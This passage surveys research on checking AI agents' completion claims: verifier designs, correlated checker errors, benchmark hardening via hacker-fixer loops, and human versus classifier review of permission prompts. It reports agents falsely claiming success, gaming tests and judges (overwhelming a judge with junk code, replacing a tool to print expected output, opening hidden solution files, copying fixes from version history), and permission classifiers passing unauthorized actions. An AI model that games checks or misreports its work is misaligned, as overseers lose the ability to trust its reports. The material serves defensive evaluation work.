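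These detection rates also do not show how many true claims the judge would reject. Suppose Codex makes 1,000 completion claims, of which 218 are false, as in Bai and colleagues' main test. A judge that catches 80.9% of the false claims misses 42. It also rejects 39 true claims if its false-alarm rate is 5%, or 156 if the rate is 20%.

Checking each movement separately was less useful. Bai and colleagues wrote programs to test whether the robot had grasped or placed an object. The programs agreed with human labels for 97.3% of grasps and 80.0% of placements, but reporting their results to the agent barely reduced its false claims. A robot can place every domino successfully but space them incorrectly.

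### Verifiers that gather their own evidence

*AJ-Bench* (2026) compared judges that could use tools and inspect the environment with judges that couldn't. This access raised the average F1 score by 0.13. F1 combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1.

VeriCUA, the system that Sun and colleagues built, shows how an investigating verifier can work. It starts after the agent has finished:

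1. It inspects the application to learn where evidence might be, such as a folder of saved notes or a database.
2. It turns the user's instruction into specific requirements and marks the ones that are mandatory.
3. For each unresolved requirement, it chooses what to inspect next, using either the screen or code.
4. Fixed rules combine the findings into "success", "fail" or no decision.

VeriCUA can use the agent's completion message to decide where to look, but not as evidence that a requirement was met. On a live machine, it needs only one reading of stored data to confirm a requirement, but it needs contrary evidence from two separate inspections to rule that a requirement wasn't met. It abstains if no mandatory requirement has failed but at least one remains unresolved. In one example, the user asked for one video and the agent recorded three. VeriCUA found the extra clips in the phone's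 media records, while two simpler checkers accepted the run.

Sun and colleagues compared VeriCUA with a judge that saw the instruction and the final screenshot, and with a checking program that a model wrote for each task without first inspecting the application. All three checkers and the agents they checked used Gemini 3 Flash. The table gives each checker's accuracy, with its false-accept rate in parentheses.

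| Test environment | Screenshot judge | Model-written program | VeriCUA | Runs on which VeriCUA abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone) | 78.4% (15.4%) | 82.4% (16.9%) | 90.5% (7.7%) | 18% |
| OSWorld (desktop) | 73.4% (27.9%) | 75.9% (25.9%) | 79.5% (13.9%) | 22% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 71.6% (24.8%) | 76.9% (21.7%) | 86.4% (5.4%) | 30% |

These accuracy figures count an abstention as a rejection. When VeriCUA did not abstain, its verdicts were correct between 88.7% and 95.1% of the time. But it accepted only 60% of the successful runs on ScienceBoard, so an operator would need a person or another checker to review many good results.

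On AndroidWorld, VeriCUA could decide 45% of runs when it was limited to the screen and 82% when it could also read files and databases. In both cases, it falsely accepted 3 of the 41 failed runs.

The results also show that coded checks aren't always reliable. The model-written programs sometimes looked for data in the wrong place, especially in unfamiliar scientific software. The benchmarks' official state checks contain errors too. VeriCUA accepted 28 OSWorld runs that the official check had marked as failed, and Sun and colleagues estimate that about 18 of these had succeeded. All the accuracy figures in the table are therefore approximate.

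VeriCUA has less of an advantage when it can't inspect the live machine. On the 1,019 recorded runs, it agreed with human labels 87.2% of the time, compared with 87.0% for a single call to the same model. It was much better on the hardest runs, at 70.4% against 57.0%, but a single call to Claude Opus 4.8 nearly matched it there and did better overall.

It also used roughly 345,000 to 378,000 tokens (the units of text and image data that a model processes) per recorded run, while three simpler judges together used about 35,000. On live machines, VeriCUA needed about 39,000 tokens and 97 seconds per run, compared with 16,000 tokens and 60 seconds for a model-written program. For recordings, an operator should therefore try a single call to a stronger model before running a long investigation. An investigation is easier to justify when the verifier can query the records that show whether the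 task was done.

### When the checker sees only a summary

Checkers often receive a shortened record of a long agent run. In *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026) measured how shortening the record affects verdicts that were correct when the checker had the full version. They used seven models and four benchmarks, which covered task success, safety and the quality of individual steps.

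When several small actions appeared as one, 31.0% of the checker's correct verdicts became wrong or unusable. The share was 30.9% when another agent had done part of the work and the checker saw only that agent's result, and 20.3% when older parts of the history were removed.

Checkers responded differently to missing evidence. With combined actions, judges that gave a direct verdict lost 16.4% of their correct verdicts, nearly all of which became wrong. Judges that first had to identify their evidence lost 34.5%, but only 10.6% of their correct verdicts became wrong, while the other 24.0% ended without a verdict. A checker that withholds its verdict when evidence is missing is usually safer than one that guesses, even though losing more correct verdicts makes it look less reliable.

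Restoring the hidden records recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts. In a smaller test with two models, asking again with the same shortened record recovered 23% to 33%. Restoring the order and names of the actions, but not their contents, recovered 34% to 54%, and restoring everything recovered 74% to 83%.

An operator who shortens logs to save money should keep the originals where the checker can retrieve them. If a support agent passes a refund to a finance agent and receives only "completed", having a second model read that word adds little. The checker needs the finance agent's tool calls or access to the payment record.

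### Reading the agent's internal state

Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, tried a different source of evidence, the numbers a language model computes internally while it works. They collected 3,210 runs of three small open models. Some tasks worked normally, and others had broken tools or missing files. People marked whether each final report overstated what the agent had done.

The researchers then trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier, on the model's internal values at the first step, the last few steps and the final report. The probe scored between 0.91 and 0.93 AUROC on tasks it hadn't seen, depending on the model. The best judge, which read the agent's transcript and files, scored between 0.83 and 0.84. The judges were DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o-mini, so newer models might narrow the gap.

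The probe can also be used before the agent finishes, because in runs that ended with an overstated report, the estimated risk was already higher during the work. When the estimate passed a threshold, Xu and colleagues had the agent review its evidence and correct its report. With a neutral prompt, this reduced the share of overstated reports from 57.9% to 19.3% for Gemma3-12B and from 73.6% to 16.4% for Qwen3-8B. An instruction to report failures honestly, used alone, reduced the share to 37.7% and 33.1%. Combining the two methods reduced it to 14.0% and 9.8%.

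Many operators couldn't use this method, because companies that sell access to closed models don't usually reveal these internal values. The tests also didn't include any models close to the current frontier. More fundamentally, the probe compares an agent's report with what happened in its own run, so it can't be expected to catch a false result returned by a tool.

### How much a second checker adds

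The value of a second checker depends on how independent it is of the first. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written versions of ordinary software fail independently. Programmers at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of the same program, and the researchers ran each on a million test inputs. Several versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, which can happen when people working separately find the same part of a problem difficult.

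Language models share errors too. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel and colleagues (2025) found that model judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. This extends earlier findings of self-preference, a judge's tendency to favor its own output. Both studies mostly examined answers to questions, so they don't show how correlated models' errors are when checking completion claims.

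The effect of correlation is easy to calculate. Suppose two checkers each accept a share a of false claims, and the correlation between these errors is r. The share that both accept is

a² + r·a·(1 − a)

The next table applies this to the earlier example, in which 5% of claims are false and a read-back catches 90% of the false ones. It assumes that the second check costs 50 cents and raises no false alarms, and that repairing an error costs $20.

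| Correlation | False claims that pass both checks | Share of the first check's misses that the second catches | Loss per false claim at which the second check breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 90% | about $125 |
| 0.25 | 3.3% | 68% | about $160 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% | about $230 |
| 0.75 | 7.8% | 23% | about $435 |
| 1 | 10.0% | 0% | never |

Even a moderate correlation between two checks removes much of the safety they would provide if they were independent. At a correlation of 0.5, more than five times as many false claims get through as with no correlation. A cheap second check can still be worthwhile, because the break-even loss less than doubles.

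Repeating the same check has added little. Sun and colleagues report that running a simple judge ten times raised its agreement with human labels from 82.2% to 83.5%, and from 57.4% to 58.5% on the hardest runs. They also combined several VeriCUA passes on a set of AndroidWorld runs that included many difficult cases. The best single pass agreed with the official result 79.1% of the time, and three passes of the same kind together reached 80.9%. Adding a pass that could also inspect images raised this to 87.0%. Some of this improvement remained when the number of passes was the same, so the extra pass doesn't fully explain it.

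Advani's classifier and his best judge also caught some different errors. The correlation between their scores was 0.41. Combining them raised AUROC slightly, from the classifier's 0.834 to 0.855, but added a call to a language model on every run.

Using the same model to do and check the work is less of a problem when the checker has new evidence. VeriCUA rejected about 80% of the agents' false completion reports even though it ran on the same model as the agents. None of these experiments varies both the model and the evidence, so they can't show which matters more. But when a program can compare a claim with a record, getting the record is probably a better use of money than having another company's model read the same transcript.

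### Which verdict should prevail

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, argues that a coded check's rejection should override a model judge's approval, and never the reverse. Wahi bases this on several months of running systems that automatically improve prompts for contract review and code assessment.

In some of its errors, the judge noticed the relevant details but misjudged how much they mattered. In one case, a software library contained passwords in its code and silently discarded every error. The judge noticed the error handling, described it as defensive and gave the library 4 out of 5. In another, an agent correctly flagged an illegal 36-month contract term, but the judge failed the agent for not flagging a stray semicolon instead.

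Over four rounds of changes to the judge's scoring guidelines, its exact agreement with the reference scores fell from 46.3% to 42.6%. Agreement rose to 51.9% when the judge had to write its reasons before its score. These figures are only a rough guide to agreement with people, because a model calibrated on human scores produced 39 of the 54 reference scores.

Wahi still considers judges necessary because code can't assess meaning. For example, one coded measure tested whether an agent had quoted the right passage of a contract by requiring at least 50% word overlap with a reference passage. Agents sometimes quoted only the important sentence, which human reviewers accepted but the program rejected. If the program had the final say, these correct answers would fail even if a judge accepted them.

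Requiring a claim to pass every check also increases false alarms. Suppose a coded check accepts 10% of false claims and rejects 2% of true ones, while a judge accepts 30% of false claims and rejects 10% of true ones. If their errors are independent, requiring a claim to pass both lowers the false-accept rate to 3% but raises the false-alarm rate to about 12%.

A coded check should therefore be able to reject a completion claim only on facts it can establish reliably. In the refund example, a program can reject the claim if the payment system has no refund for that order, however convincing the agent's explanation is. But a program that counts matching words in a description of the item's condition shouldn't be able to overrule a judge or a person who has looked at the photographs.

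## Checks that agents satisfy without doing the work

A check's false-accept rate depends on the mix of failures it receives. Suppose a check catches 95% of ordinary failures but always passes one shortcut. If 1% of failed runs use the shortcut, the false-accept rate is about 6%. If half of them do, the same check has a false-accept rate of about 53%.

Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent satisfies a check or score without doing the work it was meant to measure. Reinforcement learning can cause this. A model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. A shortcut that passes the check earns the same score as honest work.

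Selection can have the same effect without any training. Suppose an agent can't do a task but may retry until the check accepts its work. If the check has a 6% chance of wrongly accepting each attempt, and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of 20 attempts is 71%. A company that tries many prompts and keeps the one with the highest pass rate takes a similar risk. The accuracy figures for automated checkers mostly come from agents that were not trained or selected against those checkers, so the figures may be too optimistic for agents that were.

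### What agents learn from an imperfect reward

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from training an agent on tasks in simulated phone apps. The verifier compares each change the agent makes with the required changes, using exact matching for details such as ID numbers and a model judge for text. In search tasks, the only required action was to send the user an answer. The agent learned to fill this message with increasingly complex code that contained no useful information but overwhelmed the judge, which accepted the message. Adding a general check on the message's style stopped the problem.

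On 450 runs that people had labeled, 99% of the runs the verifier accepted were successful, compared with 53% for a model judge alone. The runs came from various models attempting the benchmark, so the 99% doesn't measure how well the verifier would do against an agent in training.

A reward can also leave the completion claim unchecked. *EnvOpt* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training task, built by an AI agent, in which a model had to deliver audio clips through an approved route and report the delivery accurately. In two attempts, the model tried to deliver the clips before it had permission, and the tool rejected the request. It apologized and explained the problem in one attempt, but told the user that it had delivered the clips in the other. In both attempts, the model later obtained permission and completed the delivery. Both received full reward because the check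 covered the clips, the receipt and the final state, but not the conversation.

This is a single case, and training didn't favor the false claim. The training method updates the model using differences in score between attempts at the same task, so equal scores provided no training signal about honesty. A developer who wants truthful reports has to score them, for example by comparing each claim with the tool log as it stood when the agent made the claim.

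In another task, a model that did nothing earned a reward of 0.2 because a record that counted toward the score already existed at the start. A read-back done only after the action can lead to the same mistake.

### How many checks an agent can pass without the work

Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, looked for such weaknesses in 1,968 command-line tasks from five agent benchmarks. They told three models to pass each task's check without solving the task, and didn't show them the check's code. The models succeeded on 323 tasks (16%). A model judge decided which of the passing runs were hacks, and the researchers found no mistakes when they reviewed the first 49 affected tasks by hand.

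In one task, the agent had to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Some agents instead replaced the program that lists the resolutions with a script that printed the expected answer. A read-back can fail in the same way if it relies on a tool that the agent can change.

The 16% is uncertain. A later paper, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), reports 409 of 1,860 tasks (22%). Both papers report 3,632 successful hacks among 4,848 passing runs, so they appear to describe the same runs with different ways of counting tasks. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark, the count rises from 13 of 89 tasks in the earlier paper to 47 in the later one.

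These figures also show what the checks allow when someone asks an agent to cheat, and agents can behave very differently when nobody asks. In November 2025, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published the results of a search through its own evaluation logs. Of 498 software-repair tasks, OpenAI's o4-mini passed five by fitting its code to the tests, and o3 passed two by looking up a later version of the software. CAISI found no successful cases of either kind for the other three models.

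Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. For instance, agents sometimes edited the test files, but this never worked because the scoring system restored the original files before grading. CAISI used a language model to search the logs, so it may have missed cases. The models it tested are also now old.

### Repairing a check without rejecting honest work

Zhong and colleagues built an automatic procedure for repairing checks, which they call a hacker-fixer loop. It uses three agents:

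1. The hacker tries up to three times to pass the check without doing the task. In the full version, it can read the check's code.
2. If the hacker succeeds, the fixer changes the check to reject that exploit.
3. The solver attempts the task honestly. If the new check rejects its work, the program discards the change and tells the fixer what went wrong.

The loop repeats until the hacker fails or the budget runs out.

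One experiment shows why the loop needs the solver. The researchers applied the loop to KernelBench, whose tasks require fast programs for graphics chips, but replaced the solver with a single stored solution to save money. The final check stopped every attack in the evaluation but also rejected every honest attempt, because the repairs had blocked a standard programming function that the stored solution didn't use. When the researchers had a model relax two of the defenses, the check again accepted nearly all honest work and still stopped the attacks.

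Zeng and colleagues made the procedure stronger. They moved the check to a separate machine and copied over only the files it needed, so the agent couldn't tamper with the check. Each repaired check then had to pass a review and accept both a set of known honest solutions and a new solution from a solver that hadn't seen the check. They used a weaker model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to repair 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, and tested the results with stronger models such as Claude Opus 5.

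| Tasks and attacker | Attacks that succeed, before and after repair | Honest attempts that pass, before and after repair |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% → 0% | 98% → 0%, then 98% after relaxing |
| Terminal-Bench, first version of the loop, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% → 17% | 76% → 65% |
| Terminal-Bench, later version, Claude Opus 5 | 70% → 12% | 93% → 91% |
| The same, but Opus 5 can read the check | 99% → 63% | 93% → 91% |

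The two Terminal-Bench experiments used different tasks and attackers, so the table doesn't show exactly how much the later version improved. In Zeng and colleagues' own comparisons, which are more informative, honest passes fell to 71% without the three tests of each repair. When the hacker couldn't read the check during the repairs, Opus 5 later succeeded in 26% of its attacks, compared with 12% when the hacker could. An operator who wants to strengthen a check should therefore let the attacking agent see how it works.

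Honest passes dropped from 76% to 65%, so the first version rejected about one in seven of the honest attempts that would previously have passed. If agents try a shortcut in 10% of runs and work honestly in the rest, then at the rates in the table, hacks fall from 5.4% to 2.8% of accepted runs.

Some checks can't be fixed by changing their code. One Terminal-Bench task requires the agent to erase a file securely by overwriting it several times. From inside the test environment, the result looks the same as ordinary deletion. To check such a claim, an operator would need access to the underlying disk or a log that the agent can't alter.

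### Tests that accept wrong code

Wrong code can also pass a test suite when nobody has told the agent to cheat. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, studied the runs used to train a coding model, SWE-agent-LM-32B, which were included because their code had passed the tasks' tests. Rajan ran the code from 873 of these runs alongside the correct fix. In 169 of them (19.4%), the code gave a different answer from the fix in a case that the task description covered.

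A model reviewed the 169 cases where the answers differed and judged 60 to be wrong fixes, or 6.9% of the 873. It considered 91 harmless, such as those that returned the same items in another order, and was unsure about the other 18. Combining this review with a second model's puts the share of wrong fixes between 6.4% and 10.5%, depending on how the two are combined. No person labeled the cases. Some of the wrong fixes checked for the exact input in the test, and others were incomplete, such as one that loaded 400 of 589 required components.

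Tests added to strengthen a check can also be wrong. In a separate experiment on 11 tasks, Rajan had a language model write tests to catch known wrong fixes. Of the 105 tests with a clear result, 65 (61.9%) rejected the correct solution. Running each new test on the correct solution filters these out.

Some of the remaining tests may accept both the correct code and the wrong code. A model judged whether each one would catch its target, but 16 of the 42 approvals that Rajan could verify by running the code were mistaken. Running every new test on both versions is safer. With this rule, Rajan later obtained working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the training data. Such a test could still reject other correct solutions, as the KernelBench repairs did, so it also needs to be run on several honest solutions.

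A test suite's error rate also depends on which agent wrote the code. On 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote code that passed the tests but behaved differently from the correct fix on 22% of tasks. With the same instructions, Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 58%. Both models had seen part of the correct fix, and without it Sonnet 5.5's rate was 32%. A false-accept rate measured with an older model may therefore be too low for a newer one.

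### Deliberate exploitation and weak checks

Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, call a pass "unearned" if the agent satisfied the check without properly doing the task. They count it as deliberate exploitation only if the record of the run contains evidence of three things:

- a specific way of bypassing the check or misrepresenting the work
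- a knowing choice by the agent to use it
- an actual or intended effect on the score

In one case of deliberate exploitation, an agent that had to write tests for a program copied the official test file from the internet. In another run, an agent retrieved only the introduction to a list of artworks, then told the user that a particular work was number 17 and falsely claimed to have verified everything. Luo and colleagues classify the second agent's pass as unearned but not as deliberate exploitation, because nothing showed that the agent was targeting a weakness in the grading.

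The distinction helps in choosing a remedy. The artwork claim needs a check that compares the answer with its source. For the copied file, the remedy is to restrict what the agent can reach, because even a better test of the code would accept the official solution.

Luo and colleagues applied their method to 3,810 passing runs from five benchmarks. The rates below are the share of passed tasks in each group for SWE-Bench Pro V1.0, a set of software tasks.

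| Model | Deliberate exploitation | Other unearned passes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 73% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 11% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 2% | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68% | 2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 4% |

Agents mostly exploited these tasks by finding the real fix in the project's version history. On the other four benchmarks, no model deliberately exploited tasks more than 13% of the time, so the high rates on these tasks are partly due to an unusually easy shortcut.

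It is too early to conclude that the newest models have become more honest, because access to the internet and to version histories varied between the tests and Luo and colleagues didn't adjust for this. The models also passed different sets of tasks, but this explains little of the drop for Claude. On the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed, Fable 5's rate was still 67%.

Labeling intent also requires some judgment. Two of the researchers labeled 39 runs as legitimate, unearned or deliberately exploitative, and they disagreed on eight. The automatic method matched their label on all 31 runs where they agreed.

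Repairs are also hard to confirm. In one task, the researchers blocked access to the version history and replayed the recorded exploit, which failed. But a copy of the protected file remained elsewhere, and an agent found it in one of seven new attempts. Replaying an old exploit shows only that one route is closed, so the operator also has to let agents attempt the repaired task again. In another task, much of three models' earlier success had come from copying a robot description from the internet. After internet access was blocked, only one of their nine new attempts succeeded honestly.

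### When agents take a shortcut

Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, planted the reference solution and the tests in a folder for each of 89 tasks. Sensors recorded whether the agent opened them, so the measurement didn't depend on a judge. Without any warning, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the files in 34.5% of runs. A general instruction to avoid unintended solutions reduced this to 15.9%, and an instruction not to open solution or test files reduced it to zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the files more often with the general instruction (59.8%) than without it (47.7%), and still opened them in 16.3% of runs when the instruction named the folder.

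Operators can usually give only the general instruction, because they don't know which shortcuts exist. That instruction helps with most of the models tested, but not enough to replace a check.

Opening the files doesn't always lead to a false claim. In one run, Claude Opus 5 used the tests, disclosed this in its final report and offered to redo the work without them. An operator can decide whether the shortcut matters after reading such a report, but not from the passing score alone.

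Agents took shortcuts more often on harder tasks. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, found the same pattern in games such as Wordle. They also had three models play ten games in a row with memory of the earlier ones. Once a model had opened a hidden file with the answer, it almost always did so again, perhaps only because it now knew where to look. Either way, an operator who catches an agent using a shortcut should recheck its other claims from the same session.

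### Whether to keep high-stakes checks out of training

One could infer that developers should keep the checks for high-stakes actions out of training and vary them. Some direct evidence supports keeping them out. The Gaia2 agent found its exploit during training, and in the digit-replacement experiment described earlier, training against an incomplete verifier raised reward while correctness fell. The gap between 12% and 63% in Opus 5's attacks also shows how much an agent can gain from knowing a check. An agent in training usually can't read the check's code, but thousands of scored attempts may reveal some of the same information.

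However, none of these studies compared how many false completion claims a check accepts from an agent trained with it and from one trained without it, so the size of the effect on completion claims is unknown. Zeng and colleagues leave training with repaired checks to future work. Rajan cites a training experiment on short programming problems in which leaky tests made a difference of only 0.20 points on held-out problems.

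Keeping a check out of training also means that training can't correct errors only that check detects. A developer could use most checks in training and reserve one for measurement. The reserved check will still become less reliable if the developer repeatedly uses it to choose between versions of the model.

The case for varying a check is clearest for its inputs. Rajan found trained code that recognized the fixed random numbers in a test and returned stored answers. Using new random numbers for each run would prevent this, and the hacker-fixer loop added unpredictable inputs to KernelBench as one of its defenses.

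Switching between checks helps only if they have different weaknesses. If an operator picks one of four checks at random, a shortcut that passes only one of them succeeds a quarter of the time, but an agent that falsifies a log all four rely on succeeds every time. An agent that can retry without penalty will also eventually get the check its shortcut passes, so a failed check should lead to an investigation, not just another attempt.

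One could argue in response that reusing a hardened check takes less work than inventing a new one. There is good evidence that repairs transfer between similar tasks. The final check for one KernelBench task combined repairs from 13 other tasks and none from its own. Repairs by weaker models also partly hold up against stronger ones. Of 295 tasks that Opus 5 could exploit before Zeng and colleagues' repairs, 201 withstood three new attempts.

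Three failed attacks on a task are weak evidence that its check is sound, since an attack that works 63% of the time would fail three times in a row about 5% of the time. Extensive repairs can also leave gaps. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan then sampled 100 tasks from the new version, and a model got wrong code past the tests on 23 of them. Reusing a hardened check is reasonable if the agent can't read it and the operator attacks it again whenever a stronger model becomes available.

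A shop that doesn't train its own model can still use a reserved check. Suppose it rewrites its refund agent's prompt until a model judge passes 95% of conversations instead of 80%. It also compares a sample of the agent's claims with the payment records, but doesn't use the results to choose the prompt. If 80% of the claims matched the records both before and after the change, the new prompt has made the agent better at satisfying the judge but not at processing refunds.

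## Trials and usage data on human review

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation. A reviewer may be asked to approve an action before the agent takes it, such as a command to delete a folder, or to judge whether finished work is correct. Someone can rightly approve a refund request and later accept a false claim that the refund went through, so the share of errors reviewers catch in one job can't be assumed to hold for the other. Most of the available data are about approvals.

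### A trial of permission prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users by default to approve actions such as running commands. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default on most of its subscription plans to "auto mode", in which a classifier built from a language model allows or blocks each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a trial comparing the two.

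A research vendor hired 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it never ran anything dangerous. The testers rejected the command in 143 cases (13.6%). The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

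Human testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people at different points and don't necessarily show fatigue, though that is the natural explanation. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose the timing, and testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through fastest.

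The trial also provides a rare measurement of how much human review adds to an automatic check. The classifier let 116 dangerous commands through, and people rejected only 6 of them (5%, 95% interval about 2% to 11%). Using both checks would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. If a person's approval could instead have overruled the classifier, 800 of the commands it blocked would have gone ahead.

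There are several reasons not to take 13.6% as a general rate for human review:

- Anthropic was testing its own product, and the result supported a change it wanted to make.
- The testers worked in an environment set up for the study. A developer who could lose their own work might read more carefully.
- The dangerous commands were planted, and clearly dangerous commands are what the classifier is built to block.
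- The published results don't include a false-alarm rate for either the testers or the classifier.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* partly fills the last gap for the classifier, reporting that an earlier version blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary work. There is no equivalent figure for people. Still, the difference between 13.6% and 89% is so large that these problems are unlikely to explain all of it. The trial is good evidence that people who answer a stream of routine prompts miss most of the rare dangerous ones.

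### What users approve in practice

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. A perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if only 3% of the commands were bad, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that people are careless. Anthropic compares this with prompts in which Claude presents a plan before starting work. Users reject 39% of those plans, so they don't approve everything the agent shows them.

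The comparison has limits, since people can reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, and few have preferences about a command that lists files. But plans may also be easier to review. A plan describes what the agent intends to do in terms the user chose, and the user reviews one plan instead of dozens of commands.

Many users have also turned off some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves some shell commands automatically. About 62% had either turned off permission checks at some point or told the program to stop asking about a shell command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt didn't contain enough information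 for an informed decision. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant harm at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

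Users chose their own mode, so the comparison wasn't randomized, and those who kept manual approval may have done so because their work was riskier. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flagged one in 1,000 manual sessions and three in 1,000 auto-mode sessions, the rates of serious harm would be 6.3 and 7.2 per 100,000 sessions, and auto mode would look slightly worse. The result is consistent with the trial but wouldn't be convincing on its own.

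### When nobody has said what is allowed

The classifier does much worse when the user's request is ambiguous. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier version on 128 software-operations tasks and found that it let through 81% of the actions that went beyond the user's authority. Anthropic had reported a miss rate of 17%, based on 52 real actions.

The rates differ mainly because Ji and colleagues deliberately wrote requests that left the task's limits unclear, while Anthropic's cases came from its employees' actual sessions. Also, 37% of the changes in the stress test were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows without running the classifier.

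Even when the classifier did evaluate an action, it blocked only about 30% of the unauthorized ones and 32% of the authorized ones, so on these requests it did no better than blocking actions at random. Anthropic found a similar weakness in its own test. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For instance, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

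In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the tasks with newer versions of three products. Claude Code's checker approved 13 of 24 unauthorized actions, Codex's approved 78 of 84, and Qwen Code's approved 28 of 35. But 132 of the 143 actions broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the tools' outputs. For example, a user might ask the agent to delete old files from a range of tickets without saying that some of the files belong to colleagues.

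The researchers then added a sentence to each request that specified which objects the agent could change, by owner, environment and project. On the same recorded actions, Claude Code's miss rate fell from 67% to 8%, and its false-alarm rate fell from 42% to 2%. When the agents repeated the complete tasks with the added sentence, they proposed no unauthorized actions in 384 runs. The added sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were complete, which a busy user's instructions might not be.

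This suggests that users' time is better spent writing a sentence about what they want at the start of a task than approving each command. The agent and the classifier can then use that information at every step, and no classifier can recover it if nobody wrote it down. A user who approves each command instead has to notice that job 48213 belongs to somebody else.

### Whether better prompts help

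A permission prompt can also hide a problem that the reviewer would recognize. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from a set of invoices. A malicious note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv, and the agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless, so nothing in the prompt suggests that the user should refuse.

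Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests, half of which were unsafe. Different groups saw different amounts of information:

| What the prompt contained | Unsafe requests approved | Proper requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact tool, file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The same, with the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
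| The same facts, with a statement connecting the earlier steps to this one | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Connecting the facts for them may also have helped, but this is uncertain because the last two rows differed by only about 8 percentage points after adjustment (95% interval from 20 points better to 4 points worse).

Even with the short description, people rejected 45% of the unsafe requests, more than three times the rate in Anthropic's trial. One likely reason is that half of the requests were unsafe and the volunteers had no other task. Unsafe requests are much rarer in real use, so a better prompt would catch fewer of them for the same reading time. Suppose one request in 1,000 is unsafe and the rates in the table still hold. Replacing the short description with the best display would add about 4.7 hours of reading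 per 1,000 requests and catch 0.3 more unsafe ones. That is about 15 hours for each additional catch, along with nearly 200 more rejections of proper requests. This could be reasonable for payments to suppliers, but not for every command a coding agent runs.

Another possible solution is to reduce the number of prompts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested two ways to do this with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned tasks, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

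People who had to approve all 18 actions blocked 60% of the seven. In a second group, a model handled eight harmless actions and asked about the other ten, which included all seven bad ones. These people blocked 54%, so removing the harmless prompts didn't make them noticeably more careful. (The session lasted only about 11 minutes, so there was less time for fatigue than in Anthropic's trial.)

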